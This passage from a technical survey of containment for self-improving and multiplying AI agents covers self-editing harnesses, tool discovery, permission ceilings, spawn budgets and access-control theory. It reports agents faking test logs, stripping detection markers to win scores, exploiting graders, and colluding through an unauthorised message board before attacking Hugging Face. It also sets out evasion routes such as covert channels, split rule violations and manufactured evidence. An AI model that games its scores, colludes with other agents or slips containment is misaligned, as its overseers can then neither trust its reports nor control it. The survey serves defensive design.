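3. The system scored the new agent on coding tasks.
4. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

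After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The model's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from the harness. A developer who tested only the model would have badly underestimated the agent, which is a practical reason to treat the model and the editable harness as one oracle.

Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents edit the archive or the method of choosing parents. They ran everything in sandboxes under human supervision, with limited web access. The agents could freely rewrite their own tools and workflows within those limits.

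In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes an agent that was supposed to run unit tests but instead wrote a fake log showing that they had passed. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers then asked the system to fix this habit. They scored each agent on how rarely it invented tool results, using special markers in the output to detect the inventions. Some agents solved the problem. Others removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one of these got a perfect score. The researchers discovered the removals because the archive recorded every code change.

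No agent in these incidents had to break its sandbox or gain a permission, so a containment check on files and connections would have found nothing wrong. But in a system like this, the score influences which code gets copied and developed further, so an agent that fakes its score can pass the faking on to its descendants. Locking the scoring program would not have been enough to stop the faking, because the program relied on markers that the agent's own code could remove.

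An agent that edits itself must not be able to edit its limits, the code that enforces them, its evaluators or any records the evaluators rely on. If it can edit the limits, it can expand its own allowlist. If it can edit the enforcing code, it can delete the check. If it can edit only the evaluators, the outer limits still hold, but it can cheat to get anything that depends on a good score, such as a larger budget or a place in the next generation.

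### The Infinity Machine

A more recent system builds all three protections into its design. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that searches for solutions to problems a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given job. Ganesan, an independent researcher, divides the system into a genome, which the agent may edit, and a kernel, which it cannot write to. (This kernel is part of the harness and is separate from an operating system's kernel.)

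The genome contains the prompts, the tools, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs and the procedure for proposing further edits. The kernel contains the scoring programs, the budget, the archive and the rules for accepting an edit. Agents work in fresh sandboxes that do not contain the kernel's files and usually have no network access. The kernel records tool calls itself, so an agent cannot pass off a fake log as evidence of what it ran.

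Grading happens in a separate sandbox. Agents see a public score, but on tasks with hidden data, the score that counts is a private one computed on that data. This protects against solutions that work only on the visible examples. The private score adds less protection when a program can check the whole answer exactly, because both scores then come from the same test.

An edit to the genome has to pass several checks.

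1. The edit may change at most 12 files, all in the genome. If any kernel file differs by a single byte, the kernel rejects the edit.
2. The kernel scores the edited agent on two groups of tasks. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The edited agent may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review.

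The last check treats a sudden large gain as a possible sign of cheating. It would have been useful against an agent that jumped to a perfect score by removing the markers, but an agent that cheated in smaller steps could stay below the threshold.

The kernel also limits spending, by default to $4 per agent run. Ganesan added this cap after one run cost $7.15. The kernel checks the total before each call to the model, so a run can exceed the cap by the price of its last call. One successful run stopped at $4.15.

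#### Little self-improvement so far

Ganesan reports that the system found several results better than the best published ones, but it did so with its original genome. Only one edit reached the gate. It added four lessons to the playbook, including advice not to repeat searches already recorded in earlier notes. The edited agent scored 0.944 on the first group of tasks, against 0.927 for the original, and tied on the second. The kernel rejected the edit because the edited agent cost 2.02 times as much.

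The gate followed its rules, but one rejection on cost is very little evidence of how it would handle a long series of edits or an edit designed to fool it. Ganesan saw no attempts to read the hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not systematically search the agents' records for them.

The results also show a drawback of a fixed kernel. Each agent run receives a named search strategy from a menu in the kernel, and the original menu suited some problems badly. The agent could not change the menu itself. Ganesan rewrote it by hand for mathematics and machine learning, and the next session in each field produced one of the system's better results. Ganesan would like a future version to propose strategies through the gate, which would move the menu into the part that the agent can edit.

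#### Graders that were protected but wrong

Agents exploited weak scoring rules four times, usually within one round of the search, and never needed to alter a grader. One task was to build the smallest possible AI model that could add ten-digit numbers, and the grader counted the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers. An agent cut the count from five to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. In a search for planets, the grader capped the credit for some kinds of signal but not others, so an agent submitted 240 single dips in starlight and 39 pairs.

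Ganesan writes that the main remaining risk is in the harness, and admits that two of the graders behind the private scores "were exploitable for a full iteration" before he fixed them. Keeping those graders out of the agents' reach had not improved the graders' rules. Anthropic's proxy had a similar problem when it correctly applied a rule that was too broad.

The agents openly described two of the four exploits in their notes, one under the heading "Review risk". Reading the notes is an easy way to catch this kind of cheating, at least while agents write it down. Ganesan attributes most of the protection to hidden data and to testing each grader on answers known to be good or bad.

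Even those tests can miss a serious mistake. In a mode with no human involvement, one agent chose a problem and wrote its grader, and the kernel froze the grader after checking it. The problem was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so the score for *v* comparisons was

(*v* − 175) / (186 − 175)

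A poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1, while the record scored 0.455 and a new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364. The kernel had confirmed that the grader accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones. A second agent had tried to fool the grader with 23 fake solutions, and the grader rejected them all. A later agent noticed that two reports of the record's score disagreed but did not work out why.

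No run found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did no damage. If one had, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the final report. Ganesan now plans to check that, among known solutions, the better ones score higher.

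## Agents that acquire new tools and skills while running

The PocketFlow proof covers every action of four types, a set that Moon and Varshney describe as "fixed by the type signature alone". If a developer later adds a fifth type, such as sending an email, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover any step that sends an email.

Some new tools don't need a new action type. In PocketFlow, calling a tool is a single action type, and the tool's name is one of its arguments. If an agent calls a tool added after the proof, the framework rejects the call because the name is not on the fixed list. The guarantee holds, but the agent can't use the tool. Many harnesses instead accept new tools while the agent runs.

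### Discovered tools and self-written tools

An agent can discover tools that others have built, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called a server publishes a list of tools with their names, descriptions and arguments. The agent's harness fetches the list and shows it to the model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a server can change its tools during a session and notify the harness, which then fetches the list again. A code editor might use this to offer different tools for different file types.

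*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found that six fix their set of tools at the start. At the other extreme, OpenAI's Codex CLI rebuilds its tool list before every request to the model, so if a server adds a tool, the agent can pick it up at the next step.

The server that provides a tool also writes its description, so a dishonest server could describe a tool that deletes files as read-only. The March 2025 version of the MCP specification, in a copy hosted by Glama (2025), warns developers not to trust these descriptions unless they come from a trusted server. It also says that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed security standard, says that protocols of this kind often let each server decide which tools to show under which credentials, and which risky changes need review.

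Other tools are written while the agent is working. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes INSTRMCP, a system that lets agents run laboratory instruments. No fixed set of tools could cover every experiment, so INSTRMCP accepts new ones during a session and saves them for later sessions. Each consists of a Python function, a list of its parameters and a description for the model. New tools go through the same consent rules and code scanner as the built-in ones, but their code has direct access to the live instruments. Containment therefore depends heavily on how well the scanner can judge arbitrary programs.

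### New tools and new effects

Suppose the test-repairing agent writes a tool called `find_flaky`, which runs the tests ten times and reports which ones pass only some of the time. The agent was already allowed to run the tests. The theorem covers every sequence of permitted actions, and `find_flaky` is a saved program that produces one such sequence, so it needs no new permission or proof.

This holds only if the tool's code has to send its actions through the check, as with any other code the agent can edit. The check must also count the tool's actions rather than the model's calls to it. If one call to `find_flaky` counts as one step, an agent limited to 20 steps can run the tests 200 times. If each test run counts as a step, the agent reaches its limit after two calls.

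Now suppose the agent finds a tool called `deploy` on an MCP server, and the tool puts the latest version of the shop's website live. The agent couldn't do that with any combination of reading files and running tests in a sandbox, so someone has to decide whether it may use the tool.

The number of new tools is a poor guide to the number of new effects. In Takashita's inventory, the 100 tools the agent could load later added no new kind of effect. His path checker could still be used on a growing tool list, but Takashita points out that discovering tools at run time changes who is responsible for keeping its map of dangerous functions complete. The developer can complete the map once if the list is fixed, but if it grows, somebody has to classify each new tool when it is added.

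An agent can also gain new capabilities through a tool it already has. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, the order and the delivery receipt are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The agent's tool list has not changed, and a check on the purchase would not reveal the problem. A refund would not help if the credential still worked afterwards.

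Zhu and Wang therefore separate permission to acquire something from permission to use it. Software outside the agent quarantines whatever the provider returns, uses the provider's records to determine what the item can do, and activates it only if that fits the task's limits. In their tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang chose these sequences themselves, so the result mainly shows that the rules work as designed. Getting the necessary records may be harder, since none of the 32 items they audited from five existing sources supplied everything needed for the decision.

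### Agent libOS

A harness can add a tool and permit its use in one step or two. In *AutoMOOSE* (2026), a system for running materials simulations, a new tool becomes available automatically to every agent whose system prompt grants permission to call it. In *Agentao* (2026), registering a tool lets the model see and call it, but a permission engine then decides whether each call may go ahead.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, builds a whole runtime around this separation. Each running agent is a process, as in an operating system, and the runtime keeps three records for it:

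- The tool table lists what the agent can ask for, including built-in tools and tools it has written.
- The permissions, which Zhang calls Capabilities, each name a resource, what the agent may do with it, and any expiry date or limit on the number of uses.
- The manifest sets a ceiling for the current task. If the operator doesn't write one, the permissions granted at launch still limit what the agent can request, but the operator can grant more later.

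The agent can change the first record by writing a tool or loading a skill, which is a package of instructions that may come with tools. Doing so neither adds to its permissions over existing resources nor raises the ceiling. The only access it gains automatically is to objects it creates.

For `find_flaky`, this would work as follows.

1. The agent submits the source code, and the runtime adds the tool to the table. The agent's permissions stay the same.
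2. When the model calls the tool, the runtime executes the code in Deno, a program for running TypeScript. The code's only entry point to the runtime is a function named `libos.syscall`.
3. Through that function, the tool asks to run the tests. The runtime treats this exactly like a request from a built-in tool.
4. The runtime checks that the process is still active, that it holds a permission for this resource, that the request is under the ceiling and within budget, and that a fixed policy or a person approves. It also requires the request to use one of its own basic operations. If all these conditions hold, the tests run.

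If the agent adds a line that uploads the results to an outside website, the runtime accepts the new version of the tool. The upload still fails, even with human approval, because the agent has no permission for that site.

Agent libOS treats discovered tools more strictly. The operator has to register each MCP server and each of its tools in advance, and the runtime checks just before every call that the registration hasn't changed. So an agent can freely invent tools from effects it already has, but it can't use `deploy` just because a server offers it.

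Two permitted effects can still be dangerous together. For example, a tool might read a confidential file and put its contents in a permitted message. Agent libOS has a second check that labels data by sensitivity and blocks it from being sent to a recipient without the right clearance. An operator can approve an exception for one exact message. The labels no longer protect the data once a trusted recipient has it, because the runtime does not control what the recipient does next.

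#### What the tests measured

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks, some of which loaded skills, registered self-written tools or attached remote ones. Each task listed which effects the runtime should allow and which it should block. Zhang also ran the same scripts on three simpler designs.

| Design | Unauthorised effects | Allowed actions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called directly | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
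| Tools with a confirmation step | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Tools restricted by category | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |

The totals differ because they include only outcomes the tests could establish. Zhang deliberately left components out of the simpler designs and simulated some of their effects, so the table is not a fair comparison with commercial products.

The tests that remove one part of Agent libOS at a time are more informative. Removing the separation between processes' stored objects let two unauthorised effects through, while removing the approval step let through none. These tests therefore don't show that approval prevents anything the other checks would miss. Every action came from a script, so the suite measured whether the runtime enforces its rules, not what a model would try.

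Zhang also ran a real model on four ordinary jobs, including repairing code and issuing a partial refund, three times each. All 12 runs succeeded without a safety failure. A separate comparison of 15 pairs of runs tested whether a model can work with a changing tool list under fixed permissions. In one run of each pair, the model saw a short list and could load more tools through skills. In the other, it saw nearly all the tools at once. Under each arrangement, 13 of the 15 runs were fully correct. The short list cut the model's input by about a third but required nearly twice as many calls to the model.

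This is reasonable evidence that the tools an agent can see can be kept separate from its permissions without making it much worse at its job, but weak evidence about a model that persistently tries to get around the runtime. Zhang says Agent libOS is not a sandbox. If an operator permits a shell, or runs an MCP server on the same machine, that program can act outside the runtime's checks with the authority of the user's account.

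### Permissions that an agent can earn

In Agent libOS, an agent's permissions stay the same until someone changes them, even if the agent proves reliable. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes letting permissions vary within a range that the user sets once.

The user's grant fixes a ceiling *B* and a smaller set of permissions, *P*₀, that are active at the start. For the test-repairing agent, *P*₀ might be reading files and running tests, while *B* also includes editing files and pushing changes to a test branch. Later, the runtime can propose a new active set. A reduction always goes through, but any other change needs evidence of a kind that the grant specifies, such as a record of successful repairs. The monitor then removes anything above the ceiling:

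*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ(proposed) ∩ *B*

If the proposal includes pushing changes to the live website, the agent doesn't get that permission, however good its record is. Only a new grant from the user, not any signal at run time, can raise *B*.

The grant also lists the kinds of change to the agent that it permits, which Zhang and Zhang call a transition envelope. A user might allow the agent to revise its plan but not to add a network tool or switch to another company's model. Any other change suspends the grant, even if all the agent's actions would still be under the ceiling, because the agent may no longer be the one the user meant to trust.

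#### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem states that, under six assumptions, every protected effect lies within at least one ceiling that a user issued, no matter how the agent has changed.

- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
- The monitor never underestimates what the agent can do with its current permissions.
- The monitor applies its admission rule correctly.
- An agent can pass on only permissions it has, and the chain of delegation is finite.
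- The agent cannot alter the monitor, its records or its log.
- A single grant must justify each action in full, so an agent can't combine parts of two grants.

The proof is a chain of inclusions. An action's real effects are among the effects the agent can achieve, which are among the effects the monitor estimates it can achieve. The monitor admits the action only if all of these estimated effects fall within the active permissions, which are within the ceiling.

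New tools challenge the second assumption most. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which a grant allows an agent only to edit a repository and run tests. The harness reloads its configuration and gains a network tool, but doesn't notify the monitor. The agent then runs the tests and sends their output to the new tool. The monitor allows what looks like an ordinary test run, and data leaves the machine. The agent can repeat this without limit, even though the other five assumptions hold.

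The July 2026 release candidate from Model Context Protocol (2026) helps a harness notice changes by giving each tool list an expiry time, after which the harness should fetch the list again. But an up-to-date list can still contain a false description, and a server can change what a tool does without changing the tool's entry in the list.

The monitor can't calculate exactly what an agent with a shell could achieve, so it has to overestimate and will sometimes reject harmless changes. The theorem also covers only single effects, not the flow of information between them, so an agent could still read a secret under one grant and reveal it under another. Agent libOS's data labels address this information-flow problem.

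#### Evidence that the agent can manufacture

An agent that must provide evidence to earn permissions may be able to manufacture that evidence. For example, an agent might earn permission to edit files by passing 50 tests, and permission to push changes by completing ten repairs. It could run 50 tests that it knows will pass, then use its new editing permission to introduce ten small bugs and repair them.

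Zhang and Zhang find the resulting limit by starting with the permissions the agent has and repeatedly adding any it could earn by using them, until nothing new appears. In this example, the process ends at the ceiling. A user who grants this range should therefore assume that a hostile agent will get everything in it.

An agent stops gaining permissions sooner if it can't produce some of the required evidence itself. If pushing changes requires a person's signature, for example, the agent can gain permission to edit but can't gain permission to push on its own. An outside audit or a test that the agent can't run on itself would have the same effect. Zhang and Zhang recommend making the most dangerous permissions depend on such evidence.

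Basing permissions on evidence that an agent could fake can still reduce accidents, because an honest but unreliable agent will have fewer permissions to misuse. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing permissions that go unused for a while, because otherwise the set of active permissions tends to grow to the maximum allowed and stay there. They object to schemes that remove the final limit once an agent has a good enough record, because the real limit is then the highest stage the agent can reach through its own conduct. They have not measured how often any of this happens in practice.

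### The cost to an agent that extends itself

The two example tools show how the main remedies differ.

| Remedy | `find_flaky`, built from existing effects | `deploy`, with a new effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unlisted tools | Refused | Refused |
| Verify each addition | Works after a new proof | Works after someone writes a rule and the proof passes |
| Fixed ceiling | Works immediately | Works only if the ceiling already includes deployment |

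Refusal is the easiest option to implement and leaves the original proof intact. Refusing new tool names prevents the agent from adding any tools, while refusing only new effects still allows tools like `find_flaky` and is equivalent to a ceiling set at the agent's starting permissions.

Verifying each new action restricts an agent's growth the least, because it can allow effects that nobody planned for. For a framework as small as PocketFlow, this takes little computer time. It is harder to decide what the new action should be allowed to do, and the agent can't be left to decide because it could write a rule that permits everything. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) sets out steps towards a machine-checkable proof for skills, but a correct proof about one addition may not be enough. For example, an agent might add an action that creates links inside its workspace.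 The action looks harmless by itself because it writes nothing outside the workspace, but it lets the agent create the kind of symbolic link that gets past a rule about the text of a path. Someone therefore has to check the new action together with all the old ones.

A ceiling removes the need to do this work for each tool, if the monitor can tell which effects a tool has. But the user has to choose the ceiling before knowing what the agent will need. A ceiling that is too high gives little protection. If it is too low, the agent has to keep stopping to ask for a new grant, which brings back the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw among Claude Code's users.

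A fixed ceiling on an agent's permitted actions slows its improvement more when the agent needs new kinds of action than when it can make better use of those it already has. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its large gains with the shell and file editor it started with, inside the same sandbox. This suggests that coding agents can improve substantially under a fixed ceiling, though a shell already permits a great deal. An agent whose job is to find and use new online services would gain much less, because nearly every useful addition would need someone else's approval.

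## Agents that start other agents or copies of themselves

Suppose a company gives an agent a $500 spending limit and an action that starts another agent with the same limit. If the agent starts 99 others, the 100 agents can together spend $50,000 without any of them breaking its limit. Moon and Varshney's theorem would still hold for each agent's run, since it covers one run at a time.

One remedy is a shared ledger that keeps a single running total of all the agents' payments, like the total a long-running agent needs for its own. If $100 is left and two agents each ask to spend $80, software that checks both requests before recording either will approve $160. The software therefore has to check and record each payment as a single step.

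The company can also make agents divide their budgets. An agent with $500 that starts a helper with $200 keeps $300 for itself. The total that the first agent and all its descendants have spent or have left is still $500, however many there are. No agent has to check a central ledger, but money can get stuck with a helper that has crashed.

Dividing a budget among agents works because spending uses up money. Reading a file does not use up the permission to read it, so such permissions need a different rule.

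### Permissions that shrink on delegation

The usual rule is that a helper never gets a permission its parent lacks. If the parent has permissions *P* and requests *R* for its helper, the helper gets *P* ∩ *R*, the permissions in both. Each helper in a chain therefore has the same permissions as its parent or fewer. For example, the test-repairing agent could start a helper to search the documentation and give it only permission to read.

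*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a control system, developed at the bank Barclays, that supplements this rule with a table of who may delegate which permissions. The system also records the chain through which each permission was passed on, and delegated permissions expire.

A helper can still get around its limits by influencing its parent. Suppose a helper with no access to payments reads a web page containing a planted instruction, then reports that a customer is owed a refund. The parent accepts the report and uses its own permissions to issue the refund. Security engineers call a program in the parent's position a confused deputy. A strict check could allow an action only if every agent whose output influenced the decision has permission to take it. But a parent acting on a helper's report would then be limited to the helper's permissions, which would make it much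 less useful to delegate research to a helper with few permissions.

Agents can also split a task so that none of them breaks a rule. Schneider's rule forbids sending messages after reading a file. If one agent reads the file and passes the contents to a second agent, which sends them out, a monitor that follows each agent separately detects no violation.

MI9 checks rules about sequences of events with finite-state machines, small programs that move from one state to the next as particular events occur. One example rule requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. MI9 keeps a separate machine for each agent, so it would miss any forbidden sequence that two agents split between them, because neither machine would reach the end. Wang and colleagues report high detection rates on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, but that is weak evidence that MI9 would catch agents that deliberately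 split a sequence.

Keeping one machine for the whole task would close the gap, as long as the agents' messages to each other don't count as sending. It would also make the rule much more restrictive, because once any of 100 agents had read a file, none of them could send a message outside the group.

### How a population of agents grows

Many harnesses ask a person or a program to approve each request to start an agent. Takashita studied whether this keeps the number of agents under control. The model is a branching process in which every agent makes *b* requests to start another agent, and the harness approves each one independently with probability *p*. An agent therefore starts *m* = *p* × *b* others on average.

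Suppose each agent makes five requests. If the harness approves 10% of them, *m* is 0.5. The first agent starts half an agent on average, the next generation contains a quarter on average, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

If the harness approves 30%, *m* is 1.5 and each generation is on average half as large again as the one before. The line may still die out by luck. Let *q* be the chance that this happens. The line dies out only if all five requests come to nothing. For each request, either the harness refuses it, with probability 0.7, or the harness approves it and the new agent's own line dies out, with probability 0.3*q*. So

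*q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁵

The smallest solution is about 0.32, so the population has a 32% chance of dying out. More than half of that risk comes from the 17% chance that the first agent starts no others. In the remaining 68% of cases, the population grows without limit. The twentieth generation has about 3,300 agents on average, including cases where the population died out.

Containment depends on whether *p* × *b* exceeds 1, so a small change in the approval rate can make the difference. The refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge this, though the harness in this second case might look strict to someone reading its log because it refuses 70% of all requests. Takashita simulated agents that make eight requests each and counted a population as having escaped if it reached 100,000. No population escaped when about 11% of requests were approved, but 21% escaped when the approval rate was about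 14%. When agents started three others on average, the populations that escaped typically took 11 generations to do so.

Takashita concludes that denying requests is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. It is insufficient above the threshold, but calling it unnecessary below is misleading, because denials often keep the population below the threshold in the first place. If every request were granted, an agent that made five requests would start five others. Populations just below the threshold can also get fairly large, with an expected total of 20 agents when *m* is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99.

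### Activation budgets

An activation budget is a fixed limit on how many agents, or agent runs, one task may start in total, and setting it doesn't require estimating *p* or *b*. With a budget of 20, including the first agent, the harness allows a new start only if the task has had fewer than 20 so far, and then adds one to the count. The total can never exceed 20, whether the harness approves 10% of requests, 30% or all of them. At 30%, the budget stops the growth, while at 10% it will rarely matter, though it will stop an unusually long line of agents.

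Takashita tested a budget of 4,096 agents on populations in which each agent started two others on average. About 90% of these populations escaped without the budget and none did with it. The second result follows from the budget itself, since a population that can never include more than 4,096 agents can't reach the 100,000 that counted as an escape.

The count must not go down when an agent finishes. Otherwise the budget limits only how many agents run at once, and a group of 20 could continue forever by starting replacements as its members stop. Scheduled runs must also count. As with payments, the harness must check and update the count in one step, or two agents could both claim the last place.

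A budget is easy to justify even if the branching model is a poor description of real agents. The model leaves out several things.

- Approvals are not independent. A harness may remember earlier refusals, a tired reviewer may approve more, and agents may learn which requests succeed.
- Agents can ask again after a refusal. At an approval rate of 10%, agents that make 15 requests instead of five start 1.5 others on average, which is above the threshold.
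- Computing power and money run out, so real growth would slow down at some point.
- The number of agents is a poor measure of harm. Twenty agents with access to a payment system may be more dangerous than 1,000 that can only read documentation.
- An agent may start a copy without sending the harness a request at all.

A model that copied its own weights to an outside machine and ran there would also defeat the budget, because no harness would count its starts. Takashita cites a 2024 paper by Pan and colleagues as a demonstration that AI systems can already copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on the separate skills that self-replication requires, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a strong upward trend in their success. These were controlled tests, and the Institute considered an attempt unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, but that judgement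 about 2025 models offers limited reassurance about later ones. To prevent such copying, a developer has to restrict access to the weights, the network and any means of paying for a server.

### Can a permission leak?

A developer who lets agents start other agents and pass on permissions will want to know whether some sequence of steps could give an agent a permission it should never have. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no procedure can answer this question for every possible system.

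The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman model builds on Anderson's table of what each user or program may do to each file or other object. Langweg's *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model* lists six basic operations that can change the table: adding or removing a permission, creating or deleting a user or program, and creating or deleting an object. A command combines some of these operations with a condition. For example, a command for starting a helper might require that the parent can read a certain file, then create the helper and give it permission to read the same file.

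The proof shows how to make such a table behave like a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the approach.

1. Each square of the tape becomes a program in the table. Permissions record which symbol is on the square, which square comes next and where the machine is currently reading.
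2. Each command carries out one step of the computation by removing some permissions and adding others.
3. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another program.
4. One special permission appears only if the machine finishes its computation and stops.

If a procedure could always determine whether the special permission will appear, it could also determine whether any computation will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

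Some systems can still be analysed despite this result. If a system can't create anything, its table has a fixed size and only finitely many possible contents. With 10 agents, 10 files and three kinds of permission, the table has 300 entries, each present or absent, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible tables. A procedure could in principle search all the tables the system can reach, although this could take far too long. An activation budget also caps the table's size, provided the system limits the number of new files and other objects too. The budget then makes the question decidable again, as well as limiting growth.

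The question is also decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in the 1976 proof about how hard this case is, which was caused by a false assumption about such systems. The restriction is a poor fit for agents because creating a helper and recording its parent takes two operations. A system limited to one operation per command therefore can't reliably distinguish an agent's own helpers from anyone else's.

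### The take-grant model

A developer can instead choose a set of rules that is easy to analyse. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes the take-grant model, a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. A procedure can determine whether this system is secure in time proportional to the system's size.

The model represents a system as points joined by arrows. The points are agents and files, and an arrow from an agent to a file might be labelled "read". Two special permissions apply between agents. If A has "take" over B, A can copy any permission that B has. If A has "grant" over B, A can give B any permission that A has. An agent can also create a new agent or file with any permissions over it, and it can give up its own permissions.

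Suppose Sam is an agent that can read the payroll file, and Xia is an agent that can't. The only link between them is that Xia has "grant" over Sam, which means Xia can give permissions to Sam. If the two cooperate, Xia can get access to the payroll file in four steps, even though it seems that nothing can pass from Sam to Xia.

1. Xia creates a helper and keeps both "take" and "grant" over it.
2. Xia gives Sam "grant" over the helper.
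3. Sam uses this to give the helper permission to read the payroll.
4. Xia takes that permission from the helper.

Creating one helper has turned a one-way link into a two-way link, and the same can be done with any take or grant link between two agents. So when every party involved is an agent that may cooperate, Xia can acquire Sam's permission exactly when a chain of take and grant links connects them, whichever way the links point.

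Developers can turn this into a practical test by finding each group of agents connected by such links and assuming that every agent in the group could get every transferable permission that any member has. A new helper joins its creator's group but adds no new permissions over existing files. If the payroll permission must not reach Xia, there can be no chain of links between Xia and Sam.

The test covers only permissions, so it would miss a case where Sam reads the payroll and writes the salaries somewhere that Xia can see, without giving Xia any permission. In July 2026, a large number of agents cooperated despite having separate tasks. This supports the assumption that agents will cooperate, which may otherwise look pessimistic when a developer has given them separate tasks.

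### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could exploit flaws in software. The experiments used tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those 1,200 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

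METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. They had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, so some of their finer counts are estimates. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

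OpenAI's experiments launched these agents, so limits on agents starting other agents would not have prevented the incident. But one agent sent hundreds of assignments through the message board, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. A harness that checked permissions only when one agent started another would have missed all of this delegation.

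Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents worked together to find a way to fool the program that scored them. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

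The agents also adopted goals from each other. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI has published a technical report on what failed. Its findings correspond to five of the six assumptions behind a containment proof.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| All effects pass through the interface | The agents had no direct internet access, but reached the internet through other services |
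| The policy captures the harm | The agents were allowed to use a shared software service, and no rule prevented them from using it to send messages |
| The rules and enforcing code stay fixed | Agents gained administrator control of some of the infrastructure around them |
| One boundary covers the whole group | Each agent had its own sandbox, but the shared service connected them |
| The trusted base is sound | Supporting software had flaws that its developers did not know about |

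The second and fourth failures needed no break-in. METR found that agents could post messages using only the permissions they needed to install software. This is the same kind of channel as the package cache that Green described.

The incident did not test Moon and Varshney's theorem, because OpenAI was not running the agents inside a verified framework. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, it found that its normal product harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This finding comes from OpenAI's own preliminary tests, and the reduction depends partly on the models following instructions.

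### Limits on communication

The most direct remedy is to give agents on separate tasks no shared place to write. Agents that need the same software packages can each have their own copy or share a read-only store. OpenAI took the service that had carried the messages out of its research agents' environment, and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services they can still reach.

Erasing the messages is much less effective. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, which happened to delete an earlier message board, but agents created a new one on July 8. OpenAI notes that the research model had been training while agents were using the earlier board, so it may have learned the habit and kept it after the messages were gone.

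Agents can also communicate with each other through websites outside the company. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that, from May 2026, agents apparently linked to OpenAI used a public website as a message board, although they were supposed to have only read access to the internet. During one five-day period, the site's human moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

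Agents meant to work as a team need a way to exchange messages, and OpenAI provides a collaboration tool for this. A check on such a tool can restrict messages to agents on the same task, identify the sender, limit the number of messages and keep a record that the agents can't alter. It can't reliably distinguish a useful finding from a harmful suggestion, for the same reasons that it can't judge messages to people. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to be more resistant to messages from unverified sources.

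### Stopping the whole group

If an operator stops only the agent that caused a problem, the agents it started and the runs it scheduled may continue. To stop them all, the harness needs a record of which agent started each of the others. It should first block new starts, because otherwise an agent could create a replacement before the harness reaches it. It can then stop every descendant, cancel scheduled runs and revoke any credentials the agents were using. The record and the stop command both have to be outside the agents' control.

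A record of which agent started which would not have been enough in July, because the 1,200 agents were connected by messages rather than by descent. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19. By July 23 it believed it had shut down everything using the research model's family, but it found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. It is now developing tools that can stop evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

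Someone also has to decide to use such a tool. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to one of these evaluations and noticed that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

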